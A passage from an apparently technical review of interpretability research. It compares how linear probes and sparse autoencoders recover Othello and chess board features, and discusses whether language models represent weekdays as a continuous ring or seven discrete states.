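Researchers have suggested that the network can use shortcuts late in the game. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be legal, so simpler features, such as whether an empty square is next to the player's own discs, might be enough. But ownership still matters, because editing it after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may combine several methods, or make a rough prediction early and refine it once it has computed the board state. So a dictionary trained on this network could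 contain latents for flips or shortcuts that describe real steps in the network's computation but match nothing on a list of mine, theirs and empty.

The list also treats each square separately. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) takes the mine/theirs labels as given and points out that square and colour are distinct concepts, and that separate linear probes ignore this structure.

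### Other Othello networks and chess

Hazineh and colleagues got nearly the same probe results from their own network. Linear probes were 75–76% accurate with colour labels and 91–99.5% accurate with ownership labels, depending on the layer. The researchers also edited one layer at a time and compared the network's output with its output for a real game that led to the intended board. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no visible effect, although the probes were close to their highest accuracy there. The researchers suggest that the network has already used the board by then.

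Smaller networks showed a wider gap between what a probe could decode and what the network used. A one-layer network with a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and its probe accuracy was similar to that of the first layer of larger networks. But editing the board representation had no causal effect in one-layer networks. A network with four layers and one head per layer behaved much like the full-size one. So "mine", "theirs" and "empty" can be the right ground truth for one Othello network and the wrong one for a shallower network trained on the same kind of games.

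Li and colleagues got worse results from another network, trained on about 140,000 games between human players. It made more illegal predictions (5.17%), and its best non-linear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reported that the linear approach also gave poor results on this network, and suspected that the network had too little data.

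Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model had a next-move error rate below 0.1%. The researchers then fitted linear maps between pairs of models to see how well their internal representations of the same games aligned. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, which the researchers regard as stronger evidence that language models learn the board than probing provides.

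However, these results are little evidence about whether the models store ownership, because the models could also align if they all store colour or share simpler information, such as which squares are occupied. The comparison also used versions trained on only 20,000 games, and these versions still chose illegal moves on 24–38% of turns in the random games.

Chess is a harder test because the two sides are less alike, with White's pawns moving up the board and Black's moving down. Karvonen trained networks on 16 million human chess games and fitted one set of linear probes at White's moves and another at Black's. The best probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. He then chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for it, such as "my pawn" on C2. The share of the network's moves that were legal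 without that piece rose from about 41% to 92%.

Separate probes for each player can't show whether a model tracks colour or ownership, because each set uses only one player's turns. But Karvonen and colleagues report that linear probes on chess models worked only with "mine" and "yours" labels and failed with white and black, so chess needed the same relabelling as Othello. Yet *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trains linear probes on chess models with fixed colour labels, as in the first Othello study. If such a probe scores badly on a network that stores ownership, the labels may be the cause, even if the network tracks every piece correctly.

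## Sparse autoencoders scored against the Othello board

Linear probes can read almost the whole board from an Othello network when the squares are labeled "mine", "theirs" and "empty". These labels seemed to give researchers a correct list of reference features, and in 2024 several researchers trained SAEs on such networks to see whether the latents would match it. Most features on the list had no single matching latent. The earlier mistake of labeling squares black and white could not explain this result, and researchers disagreed about whether the SAEs had failed or the list was still wrong.

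### Nine of 180 features

Robert Huben, who co-wrote an early paper on SAEs for language models, trained his own version of Othello-GPT. He used the same architecture as the original but 640,000 training games instead of 20 million. About 5% of its predictions were illegal moves, compared with 0.01% for the original.

Huben first trained linear probes on layer 6, near the end of the eight-layer network, using the middle 52 turns of each game. The probes misclassified 10% of squares. He then computed an AUROC for each of the 192 combinations of a square and a state. The score for each state was the probe's output for that state minus the average of its outputs for the other two. Every combination had an AUROC above 0.9 except the 12 for the four central squares, which are occupied from the start. That left 180 features, three for each of 60 squares, that a linear method could find in this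 network.

Huben's SAE had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the activations. Its reconstruction left 17% of the variance unexplained. On average, about 122 latents were active at once. Huben considered this sparse enough because a dictionary that matched the list exactly would need 64 active latents for every position, one per square, plus any for other features.

The SAE had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9 for only nine of the 60 "empty" features and none of the 120 ownership features. The best ownership latent scored 0.86, for a corner, and the best one away from the corners scored 0.83. Huben points out that emptiness and corners are the easy cases. The move list alone shows which squares are empty, and a disc in a corner never flips, so it always belongs to whoever played it.

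The 0.9 threshold is hard to reach for a latent that covers only some cases of a feature. Even if it never fires wrongly, it must fire on at least 80% of the feature's occurrences.

The uneven result persisted when Huben repeated the training with ten random seeds. The SAEs repeatedly learned features for the corners and for the squares around the centre, which are playable from the beginning of the game. Corners were the only squares where any latent separated "mine" from "theirs" with an AUROC above 0.9.

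Some latents that matched nothing on the list still had a clear meaning. One fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and fired more weakly when the squares from E2 to E6 did. Huben found such patterns hard to spot by eye and could not analyse most of the latents, so it is unknown how many of the unmatched latents describe the board in some other way.

After other researchers commented on the results, Huben tried earlier layers and "untied" weights, which let the encoder and decoder learn separate directions. The best SAE then matched 33 of the 180 features. Another team, which included Andy Arditi, had trained SAEs of various sizes on layer 6 of the original, more accurate network. It reported extremely similar results but did not publish figures.

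### "You don't get to pick the ontology"

Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the SAE training library SAELens, objected to the conclusion that SAEs had missed most of the network's interesting features. He argued that "you don't get to pick the ontology", or set of descriptive categories. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network stores it in the form the probe extracts. Nobody understood Othello-GPT's algorithm well enough to say what a correct dictionary of it would contain. Bloom saw the result less as a failure than as the SAE finding something other than what Huben expected. But he did expect the SAE to find latents for legal moves, because predicting those is the network's task.

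Huben agreed that researchers cannot choose the network's ontology, and he softened his abstract. But he thought the result mattered even if Bloom was right. Suppose a network has one set of features that people understand and another that they don't, and an SAE finds many interpretable features but misses the first set. Researchers studying a much more capable AI system could then overlook the description they most needed. He meant his experiment as a counterexample to the assumption that an SAE will find a human-understandable ontology whenever one exists.

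Nanda and colleagues had already changed Othello-GPT's moves by editing its representations of "mine" and "theirs", so the network uses at least some of the missing features. This supports Huben's reply, which would be weak if ownership were merely decodable. It does not show that each feature should have its own latent. A dictionary could represent ownership through several latents together, and Huben's count would exclude it.

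The discussion produced three explanations for the low count: the SAE was poorly trained, it had learned combinations of squares instead of single squares, or layer 6 was the wrong place to look for single squares. These explanations are compatible, and each has some evidence.

### How much better training helps

Huben trained the SAE on four passes through 100,000 games, about 21 million activations in total. One commenter thought it was substantially undertrained and suggested using ten or a hundred times as much data. Bloom was concerned that the SAE had tied weights and lacked the usual decoder bias.

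Quaisley (2024), in *Research report: Alternative sparsity methods*, tested how much the training method matters by comparing several ways of making the latents sparse. He reused Huben's network and code but moved to layer 3 and untied the weights. The table shows the best result for each method, measured by the number of board features with an AUROC above 0.9.

| How the SAE enforces sparsity | Features matched | Variance unexplained |
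|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 1 | not given |
| Penalty that is lowest when one latent dominates | 21 | 7.7% |
| Penalty on all but the k largest activations | 28 | 12.3% |
| Standard penalty on the sum of activations | 29 | not given |
| Keep only the 85 largest activations | 34 | 13.2% |
| Penalty on a smoothed count of active latents | 38 | 7.9% |
| Keep the largest activations, with the number chosen for each input | 43 | 18.5% |
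| Keep the 70 largest activations and shrink the rest | 45 | 13.2% |

SAEs trained on the same network layer had anywhere from 1 to 45 matches, so a low count can partly reflect a poor dictionary. Reconstruction quality did not predict the count, since the SAE that explained the least variance had the second-most matches. Quaisley chose the settings partly by guesswork and counted matches only for SAEs that looked promising during training. He presents the results as suggestions for further study, not as strong evidence that any method is better than the standard penalty.

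Even the best of these SAEs missed 135 of the 180 features. This may be partly because Huben's network was much less accurate than the original, but Arditi's team got similar results from the original network at layer 6. Karvonen and colleagues trained larger SAEs, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on 300 million activations, about 14 times as many as Huben used. Individual latents still matched the board much less closely than linear probes did.

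### Single squares or combinations

Bloom expected the sparsity penalty to make an SAE split single-square features into combinations, like the earlier "A and B" and "A and not B", even if the network stored each square separately. If this is right, latents that match no square individually should still identify the board when taken together, which researchers can test.

Karvonen and colleagues used two measures that together test this prediction. Coverage is the average best-match F1 described earlier, so a dictionary scores 1 only if every property has its own latent.

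Board reconstruction allows several latents to contribute to predicting the same property. The researchers used 1,000 games to record every property that each latent predicted with at least 95% precision. A latent that fires only when C3 is "mine" and C4 is "theirs" would count as evidence for both, even if it rarely fires. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any latent recorded for it fired. They computed the F1 of the whole predicted board for each position, leaving out empty squares, and averaged the results.

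The paper's main text describes the 128 Othello properties as black and white discs, but according to an appendix, the scoring used "mine" and "yours". With activations only from White's turns, both sets of labels pick out the same discs. For each game, the table gives the best scores from more than 500 SAEs. These best scores all come from layer 6.

| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
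|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The Othello coverage of 0.52 is even weaker than it looks. Each player holds about 27% of the squares on average, so a latent that fired on every input would have an average F1 of up to 0.42. But the reconstruction score of 0.95 is close to the probe's, so the SAEs kept most of the information about who owned which disc and spread it over latents that each covered only some cases. The reconstruction rule could not have created this information, because it scored only 0.08 on the random network. Karvonen and colleagues give the same explanation for chess, where many latents detect a configuration such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

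This confirms Bloom's prediction, but it doesn't show that the sparsity penalty caused the combinations. The network may store combinations itself, in which case the latents describe it correctly. Quaisley's results also complicate the sparsity explanation. His SAE matched only one feature without any pressure towards sparsity, so some pressure helps an SAE find single squares. One of his sparsest SAEs, with 3.8% of activations above 0.01, matched 43 features, more than several denser ones.

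The games may also lead SAEs to learn combinations of squares. One commenter suggested that if long runs of same-coloured discs are common, an SAE can activate fewer latents by using one for each run instead of one for each square. The latent for F2 to F6 fits this suggestion. Quaisley similarly expected SAEs to match more single squares in chess, where the pieces can form more varied arrangements. Chess coverage was slightly lower than Othello coverage but further above the score for a random network, so the comparison is inconclusive.

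### What a list of board properties can miss

Karvonen and colleagues also listed properties that matter for chess strategy, based on their own knowledge of the game and earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero. The table shows how well probes and single latents matched some of these properties. The last column gives coverage for SAEs trained on a network with random weights.

| Property | Linear probe F1 | Coverage | Coverage, random network |
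|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The SAE's score of 0.96 for having a queen is little evidence that it found a feature the network had learned, since an SAE on an untrained network scored 0.93. The researchers note that such scores can be high when a property correlates with the move number or with the notation of the moves. The low score for pins does not show that the SAE failed, because even the probe reached only 0.67. The researchers say that further experiments are needed to determine whether the network represents pins at all.

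Small decisions about what to count had large effects on the scores. The researchers ignored chess pieces still on their starting squares, because their presence correlates with position in the game's text. With those pieces excluded, an SAE on the first layer, where activations contain very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01. Including them would have raised the score to 0.52.

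Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may omit relevant features and that another rule for reconstructing the board could give qualitatively different results. The coverage a faithful dictionary should reach is also unknown. If a network computes with combinations of squares, a faithful dictionary could have coverage well below 1, and a dictionary with higher coverage might describe the network less accurately.

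### Rules and patterns in the network's own neurons

Researchers can also test whether the network uses combinations by examining its neurons directly, which doesn't depend on an SAE. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a research training programme, takes this approach. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT probably computes the board state with many independent rules, each covering a small area, although they could not rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm.

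Under one such rule, if a player has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error. A dictionary that described this step accurately would need a latent for the combination, and that latent wouldn't match any single-square feature.

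Later layers use combinations to find legal moves. An Othello board has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. Each of 610 neurons detected a group of patterns that make one particular move legal, with an F1 above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns.

The researchers then switched the neurons off. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the move in question by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by about 0.03%. In the final layer, it raised the probability of the move by 15% on average. The neurons there appear to lower the probability of legal moves, which the researchers suggest helps the network spread its predictions evenly over all of them. So the network uses the patterns, but the small effects in layers 3 to 6 suggest that no single neuron there is essential.

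This weakens the case that every combination in a dictionary is a product of the sparsity penalty. But a neuron that detects a pattern doesn't necessarily write that pattern into the residual stream. Several patterns can make the same move legal, and their neurons could all add to one direction for that move. An SAE on the residual stream might then find "this move is legal" without finding the individual patterns.

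One commenter on the report questioned whether "heuristics" was the right word. When a computer circuit adds two numbers in a few parallel steps, its components also look like unrelated local checks, but together they carry out an exact algorithm. The same could be true of the network's rules. For scoring a dictionary, the name matters less than the fact that each rule involves several squares.

### Late layers and legal moves

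By layer 6, the network has to prepare its prediction, so it may need to represent which moves are legal more than who owns each square. Several results fit this explanation. Huben found the most board features in the SAEs for layers 2 and 3, with about 30 at layer 3. Another researcher, working with the original network, found that single-square latents were more common in the middle layers and rare in later ones, which mostly had latents for combinations of neighbouring squares.

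Probes become more accurate in later layers, so a loss of information does not explain this. But in Hazineh and colleagues' network, edits to the board representation had no visible effect in the last two layers. A list of single squares may therefore describe the middle layers better than the late ones, even though a probe can read the squares in both.

If late layers represent legal moves instead, SAEs should have latents for those moves. Huben found several latents that seemed to predict legal moves reasonably well, but on closer inspection they detected empty squares. They scored well because many empty squares are legal moves. His experiment therefore gives little direct support for the idea that legal-move latents had replaced the missing ones.

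The choice of layer cannot be the whole explanation either. At layer 3, where single-square latents were most common, Quaisley's best SAE still missed three quarters of the list. Ownership could be spread over several latents at that layer too, because the network is still combining partial rules to work out the board.

### Other candidates for the list

Bloom pointed out that He and colleagues had also trained dictionaries on Othello-GPT in 2024. As he understood their results, they had found examples of every type of feature that earlier probes had detected, but had not measured what share of the probe directions their dictionaries recovered. A dictionary could contain some examples of each type and still miss most of the squares.

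Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained SAEs with ten random seeds on each layer of their own Othello network. For each seed, they took the 50 latents that best predicted a square's state, with an AUROC above 0.7, and mapped which squares those latents predicted. Corners and edges dominated the first layer, while central squares became prominent in the second and fourth. They concluded that SAEs reveal clearer features than linear probes.

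The comparison does not support that conclusion well, because the two kinds of map measure different things. The SAE maps show which squares the latents predict, whereas the probe maps count neurons whose weights point in a similar direction to a probe. The results also cannot be compared with Huben's 9 or 33, because they use a lower threshold of 0.7.

Du and colleagues also proposed disc stability, a feature that earlier lists lacked. A disc is stable if no later move can flip it. They found latents that predicted stability, mostly in layers 2 to 4, with AUROCs of up to 0.95. The results varied between seeds, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that these latents may instead detect simpler features, such as discs on corners and edges.

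Their labels make this hard to rule out. A disc in a corner is always stable, so for a corner "stable" means the same as "occupied", and the two highest scores were both for corners. For edges, the labelling rule as they describe it counts any disc of either colour next to a stable one as stable. But if a black disc is in a corner, with a white disc beside it and then an empty square along the edge, Black can play on the empty square and flip the white disc, even though the rule labels it stable. The latents might still track something the network uses, but the scores do not show that it is stability.

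### A list of 700 properties

If the original list of properties was too narrow, a longer one should explain more latents. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used about 700 yes-or-no properties of the game, including ownership, colour, flipped discs, recent moves, the stage of the game and the number of legal moves. The network had six layers, played on a 6 × 6 board and predicted legal moves with 99.62% accuracy. As in the full-size game, linear probes worked much better with ownership labels than with colour labels (98.0% against 75.5%).

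Zhang's thesis fits a decision tree to each latent, rather than taking the usual approach of looking for a latent to match each property. The tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the properties to predict when the latent will fire. Because a tree can describe a combination of squares, a latent can count as explained even if it doesn't match any one property.

The thesis examines SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that takes the same input as one layer's block of neurons and replaces the block's output with its own. The table shows the percentage of latents for which a tree reached an F1 above 0.99.

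| Layer | Transcoder latents | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 58.1% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| 5 (last) | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Many of the easily explained latents in early layers track whether a player has already used a certain square. This fits Huben's finding that "empty" was the easiest state to match. Latents in later layers needed deeper trees, and Zhang suspects that many of the unexplained ones in layer 4 compute which discs flip and in which directions.

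Zhang identifies the hand-made list of properties as the main bottleneck. To check whether the trees were too simple, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees. More than 70% of latents in each kind of dictionary had an F1 above 0.9 with both a single tree and a forest. Only the forest passed that threshold for 13.3% of transcoder latents and 7.7% of SAE latents. Neither did for 13.1% of transcoder latents and 20.0% of SAE latents, which Zhang attributes to properties missing from the list.

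This is reasonable evidence that the list is incomplete, but it does not fully explain the drop from 58.1% to 1.8%. The forest comparison uses a cut-off of 0.9, while the drop concerns a cut-off of 0.99. In the last layer, 70.8% of transcoder latents pass the lower cut-off, although Zhang says most of their trees are too complicated to understand. The thesis's counts are also inconsistent, since its layer-by-layer results show only about half of all SAE latents above 0.9 with a single tree, not 70%. When a forest fails, the list may be missing a property that people would recognise, or the latent may have no simple description.

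Zhang also argues that poor training cannot be responsible, because the network remained at least 99.29% accurate when it used the dictionaries' outputs. But the training objective rewarded correct move predictions and sparsity, not accurate reconstruction of the activations, so a dictionary could preserve the network's moves while computing them differently. The last-layer dictionaries were also dense, with an average of 228 transcoder latents or 256 SAE latents active at once, although the activations have only 128 dimensions. This density may make the latents there hard to explain regardless of what the network represents.

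Zhang's interventions give more direct evidence that several latents can share one fact about the board. In one position, nine transcoder latents in layer 4 had rules involving an opponent's disc on a particular square. Switching off all nine raised the probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc from 0.02% to 7.37%. Switching off an unrelated latent had no such effect. The probability of moves that were legal only with the disc in place fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%, so the edit did not completely remove the disc from the network's representation. A similar edit to ten SAE latents, for another square, raised the probability of the moves it should make legal from 20.0% to 34.1%. All the interventions used positions from a single game, so they do not show how often latents share a fact in this way.

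## Days of the week: a line, a circle or seven separate states

In the Othello studies, researchers disagreed about which variables a network stores. Researchers agree that language models store the day of the week, but disagree about how. The accepted description changed in 2024 and was disputed again in 2026, and each version requires different reference features.

The default expectation is that a network represents each concept as one direction. For weekdays, that could mean a single direction with the days in order along it, or seven directions, one for each day. Seven perpendicular directions of equal strength would put every pair of days equally far apart, so nothing in the activations would show that Tuesday follows Monday. Engels and colleagues found a third arrangement, the circle described earlier, in GPT-2 and the open language model Mistral 7B.

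### Testing whether a feature splits

Engels and colleagues call a feature f reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- Separable: the two parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- Mixture: the inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap, and one group needs fewer dimensions because b is always zero there.

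A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. Real activations rarely meet a condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes to each:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

I(a; b) is the mutual information, or how much you can learn about one part from the other. S is its lowest value over all rotations. M is the largest share of inputs that fits inside a thin band, where v and c set the band's position and ε (here 0.1) sets its width. A high S and a low M suggest an irreducible feature.

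Suppose the seven days are equally common and lie at equal angles on a circle. A band of this width can hold at most two of them, so M is 2/7, or 29%. S is 1.95 bits, because each coordinate carries most of the information about the other. If each day had its own direction instead, a band around zero on the "Monday" direction would hold the other six days, and M would be 86%.

Seven exact points are still an awkward case for the mixture test, because a line through any two of them contains 29% of the inputs. Engels and colleagues note that activations lying between the days would lower M further. Such activations would also make the circle look more like a representation of continuous time.

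### Circles spread over many latents

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in SAEs that Bloom had trained on GPT-2 and in others they trained on three layers of Mistral 7B. They linked every pair of dictionary directions whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They also tried spectral clustering, a more elaborate grouping method. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations using only that cluster's latents and examined the shape of the result.

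They expected clustering to work because of the sparsity penalty. A dictionary with only two latents for a circle would need both active most of the time. The penalty discourages this, so the SAE is more likely to learn many latents with similar directions, which clustering can group.

In GPT-2, one cluster reconstructed the days of the week in order around a circle, another did the same for the months, and a third for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components (directions ranked by how much the data varies along them). The first component measured overall intensity, which changed the circle's radius, so the researchers suggest the full shape is closer to a cone.

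Scoring one latent at a time would have missed these circles. It might show that a latent fires on "Monday", but not that the latents together place Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

Engels and colleagues found few other features of this kind that they could interpret. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined measure of irreducibility, behind several clusters with no obvious meaning. The researchers do not know whether they failed to interpret those clusters, whether most such features have more than two dimensions, whether their clustering was too weak, or whether such features are rare. They acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, so a cluster can be irreducible without the model using it.

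### Editing the day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2's dictionary contains both circles, but the model got only 8 and 10 right, about what random guessing would give. So a circle in the activations doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

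For each layer of the two larger models, the researchers took the activations on the day's token and kept the first five principal components. They then fitted a linear map from these components to a circle with the seven days equally spaced. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. This prevented the model from using information about Monday in the rest of the activation.

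In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components. The models therefore read the starting day from the circle's plane, but the result does not show that they add by rotating around the circle.

The plane that the dictionary found could also be used to change the model's answer. The researchers measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, which is negative when the model prefers the new answer. On layer 8 of Mistral, this averaged −2.01 with the dictionary's plane and −2.58 with the plane fitted using labels. When they applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the dictionary's plane still reached −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect (0.03). So the SAE had found a plane that the model uses, even though no single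 latent represented it.

These edits used only seven points on the circle, so they would also work if the model stored seven separate states. In another test, on layer 5 of Mistral, the researchers tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle, but that answer is always one of seven days, so the test cannot show whether the model responds smoothly between them.

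### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate positions by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrases shifted the activation towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next day, as we would expect if the angle represented time throughout the week. The researchers plotted the shifts but did not test whether the model used them.

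In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of moving along the ring. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the seven days and one category for all other words.

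The output probabilities also formed a ring, because the model gave most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours. Distances between days along the activation curve and along the probability curve had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.89 when the researchers instead measured straight-line distances between the activations. For months, the correlation was 0.89 along the curves and 0.53 with straight-line distances.

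To steer the model from one day to another, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced its activation with each of 50 points along a path between the two. When the path followed the ring, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. On a straight path through the middle, probability jumped between non-adjacent days. The outputs' distance from the curve of normal outputs, summed along the whole path, was 0.34 for the ring and 0.93 for the straight path.

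They then worked in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the ring more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42).

This is good evidence that the ring's shape affects the output, but weaker evidence that points between the days have a meaning, because the high correlation comes from distances between the days themselves. The edited activation also belongs to the answer the model is about to give, not to a day it has read. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks whose answers are the concepts being studied, and that they did not edit intermediate variables in a longer calculation. They also used the known order of the days to fit the curve.

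### Evidence for seven separate states

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points between the days on the ring mean anything to a model. They built the ring in the same way but used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They edited the activation on the day's token at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect at the end of the sentence, mostly at layer 28.

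As the activation moved around the ring in equal increments, the output changed little near each day and quickly in the gaps between days, like a staircase with seven steps. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so the final output step alone could not have caused it.

The researchers also measured how much a tiny change at each point would affect layer 28. Earlier work had found that networks respond weakly to small changes around naturally occurring activations and more strongly elsewhere. Sensitivity was low in seven regions, one at each day, which extended inward and outward from the ring. If the whole ring were a natural representation, sensitivity should have been low all the way round.

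The table shows how many times more sensitive the late layer was between days than at them. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

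In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is large along the ring and modest in other directions. In GPT-2 XL, it is small even along the ring and absent elsewhere. The table therefore gives clear evidence of seven states in two of the three models.

The day names could have exaggerated the pattern, because moving around the ring changes their scores a lot. When Gupta and colleagues excluded them from the output, the effect shrank but the seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared in the scores of randomly chosen words.

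#### Time of day

If the ring represented continuous time, the hour should determine a position between two days. Gupta and colleagues tested Llama on sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock hours. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if noon sat at each day's centre and the angle advanced steadily, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. The clock time never shifted the average angle by more than 6.3 degrees.

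As Engels and colleagues had reported, early hours shifted towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represented the hour mainly outside the plane of the ring, where 99.8% of the variation between hours lay.

An intervention then tested whether the small shifts affected the time the model predicts. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same size along an off-ring direction that separates late from early moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its sign. So the model uses a representation of the time of day to predict the hour, but it does not use the angle on the ring.

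#### Uncertainty

A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean that the model is unsure which day is correct. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the balance between the two days and read layer 28 at the final full stop.

The activations mostly stayed in line with one day or the other. As the balance between the two days became more even, the activations' average distance from the centre of the ring fell by 21–27%. For days two apart, this distance fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The average angle to the nearest day hardly changed.

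Averaging all the activations would have hidden the two clusters, because their mean lies between them even if no activation does. The researchers therefore separated the clusters first, but they could not do so cleanly for adjacent days, whose clusters overlap. None of these sentences required the model to name a day, so the test does not show how the model represents uncertainty about an answer it is preparing.

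#### Ordinary text

Gupta and colleagues also examined web excerpts that ended with the name of a day, and found that the preceding text mostly moved the activations for all seven days together instead of rotating them around the ring. The original activations seemed to fill the gaps between days, because those for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. The researchers then swapped the final word of each excerpt for each of the other days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the spread to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters.

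This shows that context does not make Monday more like Tuesday. But the model computes with the original activations, without an average subtracted, and these do fall between the days' usual positions. To identify the day correctly, later layers must remove the shift or be unaffected by it.

### Why steering was smooth in one study and stepped in the other

Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer each group edited. A change at layer 28 passes through only a few more layers, so the output follows it fairly directly. After a change at layer 2, the rest of the network can suppress small movements near a day and amplify movements across a gap between days.

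They tested this explanation with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Moving the day in the question around the ring at layer 2 changed the output in steps, while moving the answer at layer 28 changed it smoothly. The two edits differ in both layer and token, so either could explain the difference. But in the sentences about trains and similar events, the steps sharpened from layer to layer after a single edit at layer 2, which supports the explanation based on depth.

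The two results may also describe different variables. Edits to the day in the question worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and had stopped working by layer 22. Edits to the answer had no effect until layer 18. The variable early in the network is a day the model has read, while the later one is a set of probabilities for the answer. Those probabilities can shift gradually from Tuesday to Wednesday even if the model has no state for "between Tuesday and Wednesday".

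Gupta and colleagues claim only that the places between the days don't seem to represent intermediate values, not that the circle is meaningless. A curve fitted in another way might pass through less sensitive regions. Researchers also don't know what causes low sensitivity or whether it reliably marks natural activations, so the seven regions are weaker evidence than the experiments on predicted hours.

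Weekdays are also an unusually favourable case for finding separate states, because language has seven names for them and none in between. Colours and years may differ. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an OpenAI text-embedding model arranges colours in a cycle of hues. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century appear to be unevenly spaced, with recent ones further apart, so a reference that spaces them evenly could have the right shape but the wrong distances.

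### How text can produce a circle

The days can form a circle even if the model has no use for the places between them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such circles to how often words appear near each other. They found that the frequency with which two months occur together depends mainly on their distance apart in the year. They proved that a word-embedding model, which learns one vector per word from these frequencies, will then give the months positions that vary in waves around the year.

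The same mathematics applies to seven days. Let C(d) measure how much more often than chance two days appear together when they are d days apart. The strength of a wave that goes around k times per week is

λₖ = C(0) + 2 [C(1) cos(2πk/7) + C(2) cos(4πk/7) + C(3) cos(6πk/7)]

and each wave places the days around a circle with a radius proportional to √λₖ. Suppose C starts at 1 and halves with every extra day of separation. The strengths are then 1.29 for one cycle per week, 0.48 for two and 0.36 for three. The first wave holds 61% of the variation between days, so a plot of the two main components shows the days in order around a circle.

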